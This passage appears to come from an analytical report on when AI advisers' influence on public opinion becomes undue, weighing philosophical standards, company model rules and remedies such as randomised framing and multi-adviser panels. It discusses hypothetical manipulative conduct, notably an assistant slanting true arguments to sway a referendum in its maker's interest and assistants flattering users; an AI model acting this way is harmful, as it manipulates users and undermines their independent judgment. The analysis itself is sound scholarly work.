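The concentration standard needs a way to measure what a company could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed one for digital platforms such as video sites, which can change what people watch or produce by changing how they rank videos. A company's performative power is the largest average change across participants that it could cause by choosing among its available actions:

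P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of participants and F is the set of actions. The term z(u) describes person u as things stand, z_f(u) describes the same person if the company took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. E averages over chance, and sup takes the largest effect of any action in F.

For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, so P is the share of people whose decision would change. In the job example, 18% of people leave when the answer opens with savings. Suppose 22% would leave if it opened with career prospects, and the new order would persuade nobody to stay. Then P is at least 0.04, and higher if some other answer would change more people's decisions.

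Measuring the effect of any one action therefore gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues took their bound from an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the top position than in the second. This difference, due only to the order of the advertisements, is about 21% of the usual click rate in the second position.

The measure counts movement in every direction. If a flattering assistant made half its users more confident in yes and the other half more confident in no, average opinion might not change, but P would be large. In the model that Hardt and colleagues study, a company has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

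P also depends on what counts as an available action. If F includes lies, any trusted adviser has enormous power, but if F includes only accurate answers, P measures the power of framing.

### What is wrong with power that nobody uses?

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares the options in a free choice to open doors. If a doorkeeper could shut any door at will, people get through only as long as he lets them, so they are not free even when every door is open. For the same reason, a wife whose husband has legal power over her is not free, however kind he is. Philosophers call this the republican idea of freedom, after the Roman republic, where a slave with a gentle master was still a slave. On this view, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices at his discretion, with little difficulty or danger.

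For Pettit, interference can occur without force, as when someone misrepresents an option by lying about it or by manipulating how a person understands it. The maker of an assistant could do this to millions of users, few of whom could tell.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes a similar argument about the algorithms behind social media and online advertising. Hamilton thinks the companies' power is objectionable even if, as some recent research suggests, their algorithms do less harm than people feared. People can't escape that power by closing their accounts, because they still live under the politicians and laws that other users vote for.

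According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, critics object that domination is just a high risk of interference. They might ask what users would have lost if a company were certain never to abuse its position. Republicans reply that a well-meaning master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character. Some republicans think effective rules that everyone knows are a sufficient check, while others require that the people affected control the power themselves. A company bound by a published and audited response policy might meet the first requirement but not the second.

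### When can people reasonably reject a policy?

The justifiability standard comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To apply the standard to a response policy, one compares the strongest objection any one person has to the policy with the strongest objection anyone has to each alternative. If the strongest objection to some alternative is weaker, people can reasonably reject the policy.

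The condition that a person would still accept benign advice after learning how it was produced concerns only one user and her own answer. Scanlon's test goes further because it applies to the rule behind all the answers and includes people who never asked for advice but have to live with the results.

Scanlon does not allow small objections to add up. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, ten million slight complaints about an assistant would weigh no more than one. They could still be enough to reject the assistant's policy if the reasons for it are even weaker.

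### Four cases

Four cases, with invented figures, show how the standards differ:

- Safety advice: an assistant correctly tells parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, and the share who do so rises from 80% to 99%.
- Job answer: the assistant opens with savings, and the share who leave their jobs falls from 20% to 18%.
- Moral framing: people ask whether grown children have a duty to take in a parent who can no longer live alone. The assistant always begins with the child's own health and career, and the share who believe in the duty falls from 50% to 25%.
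- Slight tilt: the assistant's maker opposes a tax on data centres, which is the subject of a referendum. Every sentence in the answer is true, but the arguments against the tax come first and are a little longer. Support falls from 50% to 49%.

Only the tilt is clearly not benign advice, because the maker chose the order in its own interest and voters who learned this might stop relying on the answer.

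The table measures variety as the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. If a share p says yes, that chance is 2p(1 − p). A fall of more than a fifth counts as "much more alike". For concentration, F includes only accurate answers, U is everyone who asks, and the limit is 10% of their judgments. The one-fifth and 10% limits are both arbitrary. For domination, the table assumes that nothing effective stops the maker from changing its policy.

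| Standard | Safety advice | Job answer | Moral framing | Slight tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Not undue | Not undue | Not undue | Not undue |
| Variety (chance of disagreement) | Undue (32% → 2%) | Not undue (32% → 30%) | Undue (50% → 37.5%) | Not undue (50% → 49.98%) |
| Concentration (P) | Not undue (2%) | Not undue (4%) | Undue (25%) | Not undue (3%) |
| Domination | Undue | Undue | Undue | Undue |
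| Justifiability | Not undue | Unclear | Undue | Undue |

The values of P are also assumptions. Almost all the facts about babies' sleep favour putting them on their backs, so no accurate answer could change many parents' minds. On the moral question, an answer that opens with the parent's needs might bring belief in the duty back to 50%. In the referendum, the most slanted answer that uses only true sentences might sway three voters in a hundred.

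### Which verdicts look wrong?

By the conversation standard, the tilt is acceptable, even though it is a successful attempt to decide a referendum, because each voter gets true arguments that she is free to weigh. But she may not notice their effect. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites the experiments with slanted writing assistants as evidence that AI tools can shift people's views on policy without their noticing.

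If the maker's motive makes all of these answers manipulative, then an identical answer with the same effect on the vote would be acceptable from an assistant that had learned the same order by accident in training. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises this difficulty when it asks how to judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains. It also points out that persuasion for good ends can still use manipulative means, so a good motive would not be enough to make an answer acceptable.

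The conversation standard could also be widened to cover people who stop using their own judgment. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They note that most studies measure whether people use AI or would be willing to, so nobody knows how common delegation is. But if delegation counted as undue influence, the safety advice would unduly influence every parent who simply trusted it.

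The variety standard wrongly counts agreement on the life-saving safety advice as a loss. It could exempt agreement that rests on evidence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw a similar distinction between agreement from shared evidence and agreement from the shared leanings of a few models. But somebody would then have to decide which views the evidence supports, and the standard would still fail to detect the tilt, because a one-point shift can decide a tied referendum while hardly changing how much people disagree.

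The concentration standard classifies the safety advice correctly only because the table leaves out lies. If the maker could also give false advice, it could probably persuade more than a tenth of parents to put their babies to sleep on their fronts, and the standard would then classify even its correct advice as undue. The standard also misses the tilt. Lowering the limit from 10% to 1% would catch the tilt, but it would also catch the job answer and the safety advice. No single limit works well, because the power to move 3% of voters would decide a tied referendum but wouldn't matter in one heading for 70–30. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm, and suggest using their measure to flag situations that deserve a closer look.

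The domination standard treats all four cases alike. Its defenders could say this is correct, because parents who get good advice from the assistant depend on a maker that could just as easily give them bad advice. But the standard is then a test of the maker's position and doesn't help us decide which answers to object to. It is also broad, and Hamilton accepts that the same argument applies to newspapers and television. Pettit is more selective, since he allows some people far more influence than others in the mass media, provided there are limits on who controls those media.

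The justifiability standard fits the cases best. A parent may dislike the safety advice, but a parent whose baby would be in danger without it has a far stronger objection to withholding it. Voters can object that the maker is using their trust to avoid a tax, which they have no obligation to help it do. People who believe in a duty to take in their parents can object that the assistant always starts from the other side of an open question, when varying the order would not burden anyone much.

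The job answer is less clear. A 24-year-old with no dependants might object to an answer that starts with savings, but a father of three who would run out of money has a stronger objection to one that starts with career prospects. Asking users first what matters most to them might be better for both, if they don't mind the extra question.

However, the test's result depends heavily on how people interpret "reasonably". A parent who thinks homosexuality is wrong would have rejected Claude's advice about a gay son, and anyone who calls that objection unreasonable is relying on the moral view that the parent disputes. The test helps people organise a moral disagreement but can't settle it.

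### Should "undue" apply only to individuals?

One position is that only individual exchanges can be undue, and that everything else is a side effect. To call influence undue is to accuse someone of wronging another person, who can demand that they put it right. Nobody has wronged the people who stay in their jobs in this sense, but society can still respond to the result. A city can restrict traffic because exhaust fumes make people ill, without accusing each driver of doing wrong. Similarly, a government could ask for more varied advice because society needs variety, without claiming that the existing advice was improper.

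This position also protects honest persuasion. If success alone could make influence undue, a campaigner with true arguments would be suspected of undue influence for convincing too many people.

The slight tilt is the hardest case for this view because the company intended to change the vote. Defenders can say that the hidden motive wrongs each voter. But that motive won't appear in any transcript, so an investigator would have to look at how the company chose its response policy. A standard that only protects individuals can therefore still require evidence from outside the conversation.

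### Can influence be undue for a society?

In the March 2026 working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues provide much of the case for a societal definition of undue influence, though they do not define the term. They want to protect collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. This requires people to be able to form, challenge and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion.

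In one of their examples, AI damages this capacity without overwhelming anyone. Officials who read public comments often take a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. If everyone gets help from AI, the letters together make that sign unreliable, even if officials have verified each writer's identity and every letter is acceptable on its own.

The best argument that undue influence must be defined at the level of society is that a population can lose properties that no single person has. One is the independence between people's judgments that allows their errors to cancel. Another is the condition in Golub and Jackson's theorem that no member's influence stays large as the group grows. If influence is undue only when it wrongs an individual, then influence that causes only these losses can never be undue.

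A societal standard can only add to the ordinary standard for undue influence, though, because on its own it would miss the simplest case. A carer who talks an elderly man into changing his will has no measurable effect on society, yet the term was meant to cover this kind of influence.

### Would two tests be better than one?

The third position applies the conversation standard to individual exchanges and a separate test to response policies. The most plausible version of that test combines concentration with justifiability. High performative power would not by itself make a policy's influence undue, but it would oblige the maker to justify the policy to the people it affects. The influence would be undue if those people could reasonably reject the policy.

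Used this way, the limit on P can be low. A limit of 1% is a poor definition of undue influence because it catches the safety advice, but it does little harm if it only triggers a review that the safety advice would easily pass. The review would also catch the tilt, which a limit of 10% would miss.

The two tests also call for different remedies. A court can return a gift to the giver. Nobody can identify or compensate the 200,000 people whose decisions the job answer changed, but the maker can change the policy for everyone who asks in future.

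The main objection is that this uses one word for two different wrongs. The carer betrays someone who trusted her, while the makers of the assistant in the moral case are at most unfair or careless. Calling both "undue" may make the makers' wrong sound worse than it is. But the two cases have something substantial in common, since both involve influence that people could reasonably refuse if they knew how it worked.

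Judging by the four cases, this position is the strongest. Undue influence does not need a new definition for a society, but it does need a test that applies to response policies as well as conversations. Under such a test, an AI adviser's reach affects how much its maker has to justify, but does not by itself make the influence wrong.

### What should we compare the influence with?

As the job example showed, the size of a shift depends on the baseline. Anyone applying the variety standard has to choose a baseline, and that choice can change whether the influence counts as undue.

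Suppose opinion on the duty to parents is now split 25–75. If it would have been split 50–50 without assistants, the assistants have cut the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree by a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%. But if a dominant broadcaster had already pushed opinion to 10–90, and it would have stayed there without the assistants, they have roughly doubled the chance of disagreement, from 18% to 37.5%.

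The past is a poor baseline because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing users with non-users is not much better, because even someone who has never used an AI assistant reads articles by people who use one and talks to colleagues who do. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether an AI-free human baseline still exists, because AI may shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data.

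They also ask whose alternatives the assistant is being compared with. A person who can afford a good lawyer might lose something by asking an assistant instead. For someone who can't, the alternative may be no advice, so the same answer could be a large improvement.

Performative power avoids part of the problem because it measures what would change from the present under a different policy, so nobody has to reconstruct a world without AI. But a four-point difference between two answers does not show which of them is the distortion, if either is.

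The measure can also miss influence that has already taken hold. If people have firmly adopted a view, no new answer will move them and P will be small, even if an assistant gave them the view. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can also quantify the effect of past conduct, but an investigator then has to estimate what people would have thought otherwise, which brings back the original problem.

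The justifiability standard works better because it compares a policy with the others that its maker could have adopted. The comparison requires only an alternative that gives people less to object to, even if that alternative isn't neutral.

### Who is responsible when rival assistants lean the same way?

Five companies that each serve a fifth of the population would escape both the concentration standard and Germany's audience limit. If all their assistants begin the moral question with the child's own life, each company could move 25% of its users but only 5% of the population, which is below the 10% limit. Together they could move 25% of the population. Hardt and colleagues show that the power of colluding companies adds up to that of a monopoly. But similar training can make assistants lean the same way without any agreement between their makers.

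Competition can reduce measured power, P, to zero. In one of the paper's models, two platforms each set a bar that participants such as video makers must meet, and participants choose the platform that is better for them. Once competition has pushed both bars as low as they can go, neither platform can raise its bar without losing participants to the other, so P is zero for both. This works only if people can compare what the platforms ask of them. Users who can't see that an AI adviser's advice leans one way won't leave because of it. Even where neither company can steer anyone by itself, people may still all think alike.

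It is also hard to find anyone who dominates the whole population. Each company may have power over its own users, but nobody controls the lean they share. Pettit accepts that impersonal arrangements can expose people to domination, but he holds that domination itself requires an agent with control over someone's choices.

The justifiability standard gives a simpler answer in some cases. If users could reasonably reject each of the five policies, each company is responsible for its own, whatever its rivals do. A policy that is acceptable only because other advisers differ is harder to judge. Starting with savings, for example, may be defensible when other assistants start elsewhere but become objectionable once they all start there. A company may not know how its rivals answer, and guessing might make things worse. The first position seems right here. No company has chosen the combined effect,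 and a public body that can examine all of the assistants should deal with it.

### Would this let someone manage public opinion?

A society-level standard for undue influence could become an excuse for controlling what people think. The risk is greatest with the variety standard. To restore the original level of disagreement about babies' sleep, a regulator would have to get about a fifth of parents to use an unsafe position. Nobody would propose that, but a regulator might well try to bring opinion on a moral question back to 50–50. The regulator would then be deciding how many citizens should hold each view.

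Giving the task to companies would not help. To keep its users' opinions within set limits, a company would have to monitor and steer those opinions, which is the power that the concentration and domination standards are supposed to restrain.

Governments already take an interest in such channels. Hamilton describes how Elon Musk's X complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content before an important election. Hamilton also lists the forced sale of TikTok in the United States among measures that ostensibly make platforms more accountable, because it gives American lawmakers authority over the algorithm's influence. The sale may protect users from a foreign company, but it also gives politicians more leverage over what millions of people watch.

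Pettit acknowledges that a state strong enough to protect its citizens from domination is probably strong enough to dominate them. The usual republican remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to let people challenge official decisions. Officials must give public reasons, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections.

Such safeguards work best if the standard concerns how companies behave, not what the public believes. Like Germany's audience limit, a duty to justify a response policy sets no target for opinion, so it is less dangerous than a rule about variety. But someone must still decide which objections are reasonable, and a government could easily decide that citizens might reasonably reject any response policy it dislikes. Independent judges would make this harder, though they could not stay neutral on every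 question. If they ruled that an assistant must treat the duty to one's parents as an open question, they would side against everyone who thinks the answer is obvious.

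## What can the makers of an adviser do, and what does it cost?

A regulator who wants a company to change a response policy must first show what people could reasonably reject, but the company can change the policy without showing this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models that bear on collective influence, though neither set of rules settles what to do about the job answer.

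### What do the companies say they aim for?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) addresses this most directly. Anthropic writes that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could have an "outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Claude should therefore help people weigh evidence for themselves and avoid "a homogenization of views". It may still share views and call a claim false, but by default it should not give its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion.

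Anthropic also recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending it the same message, because its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices". One example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the thousand might mean harm, but most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the facts are easy to find, so Claude can answer.

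This is the idea of a response policy, which Anthropic applies to misuse but not to framing. With the job question, the exercise would remind Claude that a 24-year-old with no dependants and a father of three may type the same words. It would not show that 180 of the thousand will leave their jobs instead of 200. Even if Claude found the best answer for the imagined crowd, everyone would still get the same answer.

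The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own" and lists "selective emphasis" among the ways of steering (OpenAI, 2025). The stated goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The first edition, from 2024, had a blunter default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. OpenAI updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026. The changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters, such as how the assistant should treat teenagers, apart from some small edits that the notes don't specify.

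The rule against steering applies to the slight tilt in the previous section, where the maker wanted voters to reject a tax. It probably doesn't cover the job answer, because nobody there has an agenda. One of OpenAI's example replies resembles the job answer. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a particular company, the approved reply mentions that most people do better with broad index funds, which hold shares in many companies. That is sound advice for almost anyone who asks, but it would stop being sound if everyone followed it, because index funds rely on other investors to work out what each company is worth.

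### Do the models do what the rules say?

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is a target that current models do not fully meet. Training can lag behind the text or teach something by accident, and it can't cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, and OpenAI reports that the results have improved over time. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many rules as possible, so they are suited to finding an answer that breaks a rule, but not a habit that shows only across a thousand acceptable answers.

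Outside tests have found that Claude gave parents in 12 countries much the same advice about a gay son, and that chatbots backed climate policies about twice as often when the policies already existed. The Claude models tested came out in 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, so their answers are weak evidence about whether it works.

Some uniformity is also deliberate. OpenAI writes that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts", which makes the assistant more predictable. That helps users and anyone who checks the model against its rules, but it also makes the assistant's advice less varied.

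Published rules can also omit important information. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic says little about how it uses the constitution in Claude's training. He adds that the constitution avoids some hard questions, such as what happens if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with the aim of an information environment people can trust. A published rule can also cause bias, as when one sentence in xAI's published instructions biased Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

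### Does a balanced answer remove the lean?

Both companies ask for balance on contested questions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax. The approved reply first explains what the revenue could pay for and why some people think higher taxes are fairer, then describes the risks to investment and growth. Neither side could complain much about this reply, but if the assistant always answered this way, every user would read the case for higher taxes first.

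The simplest remedy is to randomize the order. In the job example, 18% of people leave their jobs when savings come first and 22% when career prospects do. If half the users get each version, 20% leave. Each user still reads one of the two framings, but the effect of the order cancels out across the population.

Putting considerations in random order takes almost no computing power, but it gives some users a worse answer. The father of three should probably read about his savings first, and a parent should certainly read a safety warning before anything else. Random order is therefore best kept for considerations that seem about equally important to the person asking. It also doesn't change which considerations the answer includes or how much space each one gets.

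OpenAI tells the assistant to give each position space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. On factual questions, this prevents a fringe theory from getting half the answer. But when evidence can't settle a moral question, the division of space may depend on how widely each position is accepted. An opinion that is losing support would then also get less space in the answers people read.

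### Should the assistant ask for the user's view first?

An assistant could ask what the user thinks before it offers an opinion. One of OpenAI's examples comes close to this. A user asks whether to break up with someone, and in the approved reply the assistant says that only she can decide, then asks when her feelings started to change.

An experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gives some idea of how much protection this offers. Each of the 348 participants, recruited in Japan, judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each case, participants recorded their own answer, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical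 models, each right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

When a single AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to the AI's answer 54% of the time on income, 43% on dating and 33% on reoffending. Recording a view first evidently doesn't stop people from giving it up. But everyone answered before seeing the AI's prediction, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the AI more often if they had seen its prediction first.

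If asking first makes people rely less on the adviser, they lose some of the benefit of its advice. In the example with 10,000 independent people and one good adviser, everyone gave the adviser half weight. If they gave it a quarter instead, the typical error of the crowd's average would fall from 2.0 points to 1.0, but the typical individual error would rise from 5.4 to 7.6. Individuals would typically be less accurate, and only someone who averages their answers could use the improvement.

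An assistant that knows which way a user is leaning may also flatter her by telling her what she wants to hear. It might be safer to ask what matters to her. The assistant can then use her answer to decide whether to start with savings or career prospects, without being given a conclusion to agree with. But people come for an answer, and Anthropic says Claude is annoying when it asks more clarifying questions than a simple task needs.

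### Should the assistant show the whole range of views?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect people's different views. It can set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would.

Setting out the range of reasonable views is the most direct remedy for homogenization, because a user can only adopt a view she has heard of. Kirsten and colleagues found that models don't reliably do this unprompted. Including more views also makes answers longer, and someone who wants help wording an apology may not want to read about different philosophies of apology. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable. If the company decides, it still influences users, but at an earlier step where they are less likely to notice.

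If the user chooses the perspective, she has more control, but she has to know what to ask for. Someone who asks for advice "from a cautious point of view" will get the savings first, as she would have anyway.

An assistant that gave each answer as often as people in the population do would preserve variety best. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but it would produce the worst advice. If 60% of people know the right answer to a yes-or-no question, the assistant would be right 60% of the time, even if it could be right every time. Moral questions may have no right answer, but a user who got a minority view at random would have little reason to take it seriously.

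### Should some people get the second-best advice?

When a society benefits from people trying different things, an assistant could recommend different options to different users. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that when institutions use predictions to decide who gets a scarce good, fairness often requires some randomness, because people the model ranks lower can also have a claim to it. An assistant that gives advice doesn't decide who gets the good. But if it sends a million people after the same few jobs, random recommendations could spread the applicants out, as the coin toss did for visitors to the El Farol bar.

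The obvious objection is that some people will get advice the adviser rates as worse. Suppose a million people ask how to look for work, and the adviser estimates that one approach gets 51% of people a job within three months and another gets 50%. If its estimates are right and everyone follows its advice, recommending each approach to half of them will leave about 5,000 fewer people with a job after three months than recommending the first approach to everyone.

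The assistant doesn't have to split everyone to learn which approach is better. By the formula from the first section, a trial needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect a difference of one percentage point. If the assistant's estimate was right, about 390 fewer people find a job within the three months because of the trial, and everyone else can then get the better approach. If the estimate was wrong and the second approach is one point better, about 9,200 more of the remaining 922,000 people find jobs. A trial of this kind would also have kept a comparison group in the years when the advice in books was to lay babies on their fronts.

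The larger the gap between the options, the harder it is to justify a random choice. Nobody should randomise advice on babies' sleep now, for example. In research, a community needs people working on both approaches for years, so a short trial isn't enough, and the assistant would have to keep recommending the less promising approach to some people.

The assistant would also have to tell users what it was doing. It could explain that two approaches look almost equally good, that it picked one at random, and that the user can have the other. If she learned afterwards that her advice came from a hidden lottery, she might well reject it, which would mean it was never benign.

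A lottery that is open to everyone arguably meets OpenAI's fairness rule, which calls for "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", even though two people with the same question would get different recommendations. That difference would be hard to explain to the one whose approach failed.

### Is it better to ask several advisers?

A user who doesn't trust one assistant can ask others, and a company can put several models' answers side by side. In theory, if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

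The user, however, sees 20 answers and doesn't know which are right. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split if there are at least two advisers on each side. With K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a visible split is:

1 − [pᴷ + Kqpᴷ⁻¹] − [qᴷ + Kpqᴷ⁻¹]

The first bracket is the chance that at most one adviser is wrong, and the second is the chance that at most one is right. For the panel of 20, the result is about 61%. So the majority is almost certain to be right, and the user still sees real disagreement in most cases. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel will split more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this starts at 14 advisers.

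Few people will ask 20 assistants the same question, but asking three is more realistic. If the three are independent and each is 90% accurate, they will disagree 27% of the time.

The size of the majority tells the user how much to trust it. If a majority leads by d votes, the chance that it is right is:

1 / [1 + (q/p)ᵈ]

If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a majority that leads by three votes is right 93% of the time. A majority that leads by one vote is right 70% of the time, so a panel of five that splits three to two is no more reliable than a single adviser.

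Tsuchiya and Baba found something similar when they compared panels of different sizes. In two of the three tasks, three AIs made people more accurate than one did. In the income task, for example, people were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in either of those tasks. People's answers improved after they saw the predictions when the five AIs split four to one, but did not measurably improve when the AIs split three to two.

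People followed unanimous panels most readily, even when the panels were wrong. In some cases, a participant's first answer was right and the majority of three AIs was wrong. The table shows how often participants then kept their own answer:

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of the three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

People seem to have found it much easier to keep a correct answer when one AI disagreed with the others. But Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose at random when the AIs would agree. A profile that misled all three AIs may also have been more misleading to people, which could explain part of the difference. The AIs also gave brief explanations with their predictions instead of holding conversations, and the tasks had right answers, so the effect could be quite different when people get advice about jobs or morals.

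Correlated errors make both problems worse. In a simple model, a panel of 20 advisers, each right 90% of the time, sometimes draws on a single source, so that all of them repeat the same answer. Otherwise they answer independently. The chance that they share a source is then also the correlation between any two advisers' errors:

| Correlation | Majority is right | Visible split | All 20 wrong | A unanimous answer is right |
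|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.999% | 61% | almost never | almost always |
| 0.2 | 98% | 49% | 2% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 30% | 5% | 91% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the panel's advisers agree more often than independent advisers would, but the panel is wrong in one case out of 20, while an independent panel is almost never wrong. When all 20 advisers agree, their answer is barely more reliable than one adviser's. If people behave as they did in the experiment, they will resist these unanimous wrong answers least.

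Errors can be correlated in less extreme ways than this. Sasahara and colleagues simulated a different model of correlation and also found fewer split panels and more that were unanimously wrong. They suggest treating unexpectedly low disagreement as a warning. If advisers split less often than independent ones would, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal skill, their errors are probably related. Individual users can't do this calculation, but a company or researcher with thousands of answers could.

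Leading models share many errors, so a company that wants to offer a useful second opinion would have to look for a model that fails on different questions. That model may be less accurate on its own. On questions of value, a panel helps only if its members weigh considerations differently. Sasahara and colleagues limit their method to questions that have a right answer.

### Who can see the pattern?

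All of these remedies depend on someone knowing that there is a lean to correct. A user sees only her own conversations. Outside researchers can reveal the response policy by sending an assistant the same question thousands of times, as the Waterloo team and the Dutch data protection authority did. But their users are invented, while real users have saved preferences and past conversations, and OpenAI notes that features such as memory also shape what people get. An outside test may therefore show only the advice an assistant gives to users with no history.

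Anthropic writes that it has "visibility into patterns across many interactions" that single conversations may not reveal. Any company with such a view could count how often its answers to a common question begin with money or recommend staying, and publish the result. A random sample of 10,000 answers would estimate that share to within about one percentage point. If the company published counts from before and after each update, outsiders could see whether the default advice had changed, perhaps for hundreds of millions of people.

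Publishing these figures would be inexpensive but risky. The company would have to leave out rare questions that might identify someone. Publication would also expose the company to the kind of political pressure described in the previous section, because a government that knows how often an assistant recommends something can demand a different number. A company could also improve its score by varying the opening paragraphs of answers that all reach the same conclusion.

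To measure what people do after the conversation, the company also needs a comparison group that gets a different framing. Detecting a one-point change takes 25,000 people per group, which is few for a company with a billion users. But conversations with the assistant usually don't show who resigned, so the company would have to ask. If one person in ten replied, it would need to contact 250,000 people per group. The two groups together would be 5% of the ten million people who ask the question each year. Those who replied might also differ from those who didn't.

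If people talk to each other about the advice, some of its effect will reach the comparison group, and the measured difference will be smaller than the true effect. The friends' votes in the Facebook experiment suggest that this error could be large. A company could deal with this by giving everyone in a town the same framing and comparing towns, but it would then have far fewer independent cases and need a much larger trial.

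Many users would object to being in an experiment on whether they quit their jobs. Their objection is stronger if one version is clearly worse, and weaker if the company would be willing to give either answer to everyone. Choosing one order for all ten million people without testing it also affects their decisions, and nobody learns anything from it. Still, people should be able to find out about such trials and opt out, even though this makes the results somewhat less representative.

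A company that runs its own trials can also decide which results to publish. To guard against selective publication, independent researchers could choose the questions, and the company could run the comparison and give them the anonymous results, with no veto over publication. EU law already requires some large services to assess their effects on society, which may give regulators a reason to ask for such trials. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the reports it publishes about its models. Since the constitution says to avoid homogenization, those reports would be a natural place to show whether users' views are becoming more alike.
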